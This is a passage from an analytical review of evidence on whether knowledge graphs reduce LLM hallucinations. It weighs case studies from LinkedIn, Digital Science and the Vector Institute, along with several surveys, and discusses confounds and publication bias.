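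LinkedIn's customer-service system builds a graph from past support tickets. The graph preserves each ticket's structure and links related tickets. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model writes an answer.

LinkedIn reported in 2024 that the system had reduced the median time to resolve an issue by 28.6% over about six months. The company had randomly divided its support team into one group that used the system and another that worked manually, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen because faster workers chose the system. But the comparison measures the effect of the whole system, including the language model and the search function. A system that searched the same tickets as plain text might have saved as much time.

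Ordinary retrieval can save time. *A survey* (2026) describes a RAG chatbot that uses a company's internal Confluence pages to answer questions. Compared with manual searching, it cut the time to find an answer by about 80% for simple questions, 90% for questions that required several pages, and 95.5% for those that also required calculations. These percentages are not comparable with LinkedIn's because the test was small, with ten simple questions, and finding an answer is only one part of resolving a support issue.

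LinkedIn also compared its system with conventional text retrieval on a set of test questions. The graph system's mean reciprocal rank was 77.6% higher. This measure scores each question 1 if the first correct result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. The system's BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, was 0.32 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison tests the graph better than the one with manual work, but neither measure counts unsupported statements, and an answer can share most of its words with the reference while getting the crucial fact wrong.

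*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested the graph's effect more directly, by removing it from an assistant for a scientific facility and leaving everything else in place. The score fell by 6.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 5.0, so it is unclear whether the graph helped. A version with the graph but without the step that corrects retrieval and answers had the highest hallucination rate of the five systems tested, at 11.3%. The paper recommends improving how the system reorders search results before adding more complex components.

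### Gains on other steps

Digital Science, a research software company, uses ontologies in a pipeline that extracts biochemical reactions from articles and patents. *Unlocking biochemical reactions from scientific literature and patents* (Bobach, 2026) describes the pipeline on the blog of metaphacts, which sells knowledge-graph software. Bobach is one of the five Digital Science researchers who built the pipeline, so this is also a company's account of its own system.

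1. A program labels terms in the text using 13 ontologies and replaces them with their types. "Aspirin inhibits COX-2 in humans", for example, becomes a sentence in which a chemical inhibits a protein in a species.
2. A classifier uses this version to select passages that describe reactions.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the details from those passages in a fixed format.
4. A program rejects names that do not appear word for word in the passage or do not match the ontology labels.
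5. Another program tries to match the atoms in the starting materials with those in the products, and rejects reactions for which this fails.

Bobach says that the pipeline reduces hallucinations, but the main accuracy figure is for the second step, in which a classifier selects passages. Replacing names with types raised the classifier's accuracy and F1 from 91% to 96%. This gain is useful because it cuts the classifier's mistakes by more than half, but the figures don't measure how accurately Gemini extracts reactions from the selected passages. Bobach doesn't report how many passages were tested.

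The checks in the last two steps could prevent some extraction errors, such as invented compounds. They could also reject correct extractions, since exact matching wrongly flagged many names in the study by Wesslund and colleagues. The atom check tests whether a reaction is chemically plausible, so it could accept a plausible reaction that the passage doesn't state. To measure how the ontologies affect extraction, Digital Science would need to run the same model with and without them on the same passages and compare both sets of results with reactions that chemists had labelled.

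The Vector Institute's *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* gives a fuller comparison, but of answers rather than extraction. The institute is a Canadian non-profit research organisation, so it doesn't have the commercial interest of data.world, whose benchmark results also favoured graphs. Kore and Krishnan (2026) published the article in October 2026, but an earlier version was online by September 2025. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

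The researchers generated 100 questions with numerical answers about technology companies' quarterly financial reports. The baseline system retrieved the passages most similar to each question. The graph version found entities similar to each question in a graph that GPT-4o had extracted from the reports, then followed their links to choose passages. Accuracy rose from 40% to 55% with GPT-4o and from 36% to 56% with GPT-4o mini, reducing wrong answers by 25% and 31%.

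However, the graph version's search index combined each entity's name with the title of the report, as in "Gross Margin Percentage - 2023 Q3 AAPL". The baseline added report titles to the passages but did not include them in the vectors it used for searching. Quarterly reports from the same company are very similar, so indexing the titles could have made the right quarter much easier to find. A baseline with titles in its search index might have achieved much of the gain without a graph, but the researchers did not test one.

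The 56% result came from the best of several settings for the number of entities. Choosing a setting on the same questions used for the final score tends to overstate performance. Other graph methods did worse. A version of GraphRAG scored about 20% in early tests without prompt tuning, and a method that wrote database queries was too unreliable to include in the main comparison. With only 100 questions, GPT-4o's 15-point gain has a margin of error of about 14 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

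The article also reports that the researchers had wanted the graph to contain the financial figures, but the extraction process tended to capture relationships and omit specific values. They therefore used the graph to find passages and let the model read the figures there. The gain in accuracy came from a graph that lacked many of the facts needed to answer the questions.

### What the reviews count

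Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, reviewed methods published between 2019 and 2023. They grouped the methods by whether they use a graph when the model answers, during training, or to check the output. They concluded that graphs improve performance and reduce hallucinations, but noted that results depend on the retriever and that checks can miss errors.

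The survey quotes results from individual papers, such as a rise in ChatGPT's accuracy from 66.8% to 85.7% with RoG, but does not pool effect sizes. Its chart of trends counts the papers in each category. The survey also states that graph facts improved the correctness of small models' answers by over 80%, citing Baek and colleagues among others. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the average relative gain across eleven models was between 23% and 62%, depending on the dataset.

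Most of this evidence concerns the accuracy of answers, which measures hallucination only indirectly. The survey's main table lists extraction as a task for only two of its 18 methods. All the models are several generations old.

The survey is also misleading about how much the content of the facts matters. Agrawal and colleagues write that adding random information does not improve a model's reasoning, but the main finding of the study by Fu and colleagues was that random facts often worked about as well as matching ones. Agrawal and colleagues cite that study only as an example of research on adding graphs to training data, and they do not mention this finding.

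Later papers can make such conclusions sound firmer than they are. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found 12 studies that used knowledge graphs and called the approach promising. It states that Agrawal and colleagues "demonstrated" that graphs can reduce hallucinations, although their survey contained no experiments. Treating both reviews as evidence would count some of the same research twice. Tiwari and colleagues credit ODKE+ with reducing ontology violations, but the Apple paper does not report violation rates with and without the system's safeguards.

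Other recent reviews also focus more on why graphs should help than on measuring whether they do. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes substantial advantages but warns that graphs bring problems similar to those of ordinary RAG. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* recommends looking up identifiers, checking output with logical rules and having people review it, which is sensible given the experiments on invented codes. *External knowledge integration in large language models* (2026) covers information extraction directly and argues that it needs domain rules and access to details that are often in confidential documents. That argument fits the finding that graphs help most with facts a model has not learned, but it does not measure the benefit. *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) systematically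 reviews methods that use graphs when a model answers. A systematic search makes it harder to choose only favourable papers, but it still misses unpublished results.

### How selection can create an effect

Researchers and companies are more likely to publish a new method if it improves on the baseline, which could inflate the published gains. If graph context had no effect and many teams each tested it on 100 questions that a model gets right about half the time, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The average published gain would be nearly 6 points if teams published only the positive differences, and about 16 points if they published only statistically significant gains.

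The actual literature is less extreme than this and includes several studies with null or negative results. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that graph systems retrieved more of the relevant evidence than ordinary RAG, but also more irrelevant text. Between 37% and 55% of the context retrieved by the graph systems was relevant, compared with 63% for ordinary RAG. The paper also proposes a new graph method, which was a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of earlier ones.

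Reviewers can add further selection through their inclusion rules. Ringwald and colleagues collected 3,567 papers proposing models for relation extraction, reduced them to 1,476 using basic criteria, and analysed 104. Included papers generally had to come from a highly ranked conference or a journal with an impact factor above 10, and to have at least one citation a year. These rules make a large literature manageable and probably remove some poor research. But if positive results are easier to publish in leading venues and attract more citations, the rules also favour them. Because the review covers relation extraction in general, this limits what it can show about graph context but is not a flaw in its main purpose.

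Pooling the results would not make up for missing controls. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, random triples produced 30% to 42% of the average gain. If they could produce the same share of a pooled gain of 10 points, only about 6 or 7 points would depend on retrieving the right triples. Answer leakage would also remain in the average, however many studies a reviewer included.

An average could also hide opposite effects. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* tested four language models on two sets of questions for which ordinary retrieval had missed some of the evidence. Using a graph to find the missing passages improved accuracy for all four models. Adding facts from the same graph to the prompt helped some and harmed others. When ordinary retrieval had already found nearly all the evidence, using the graph to search for more made almost no difference.
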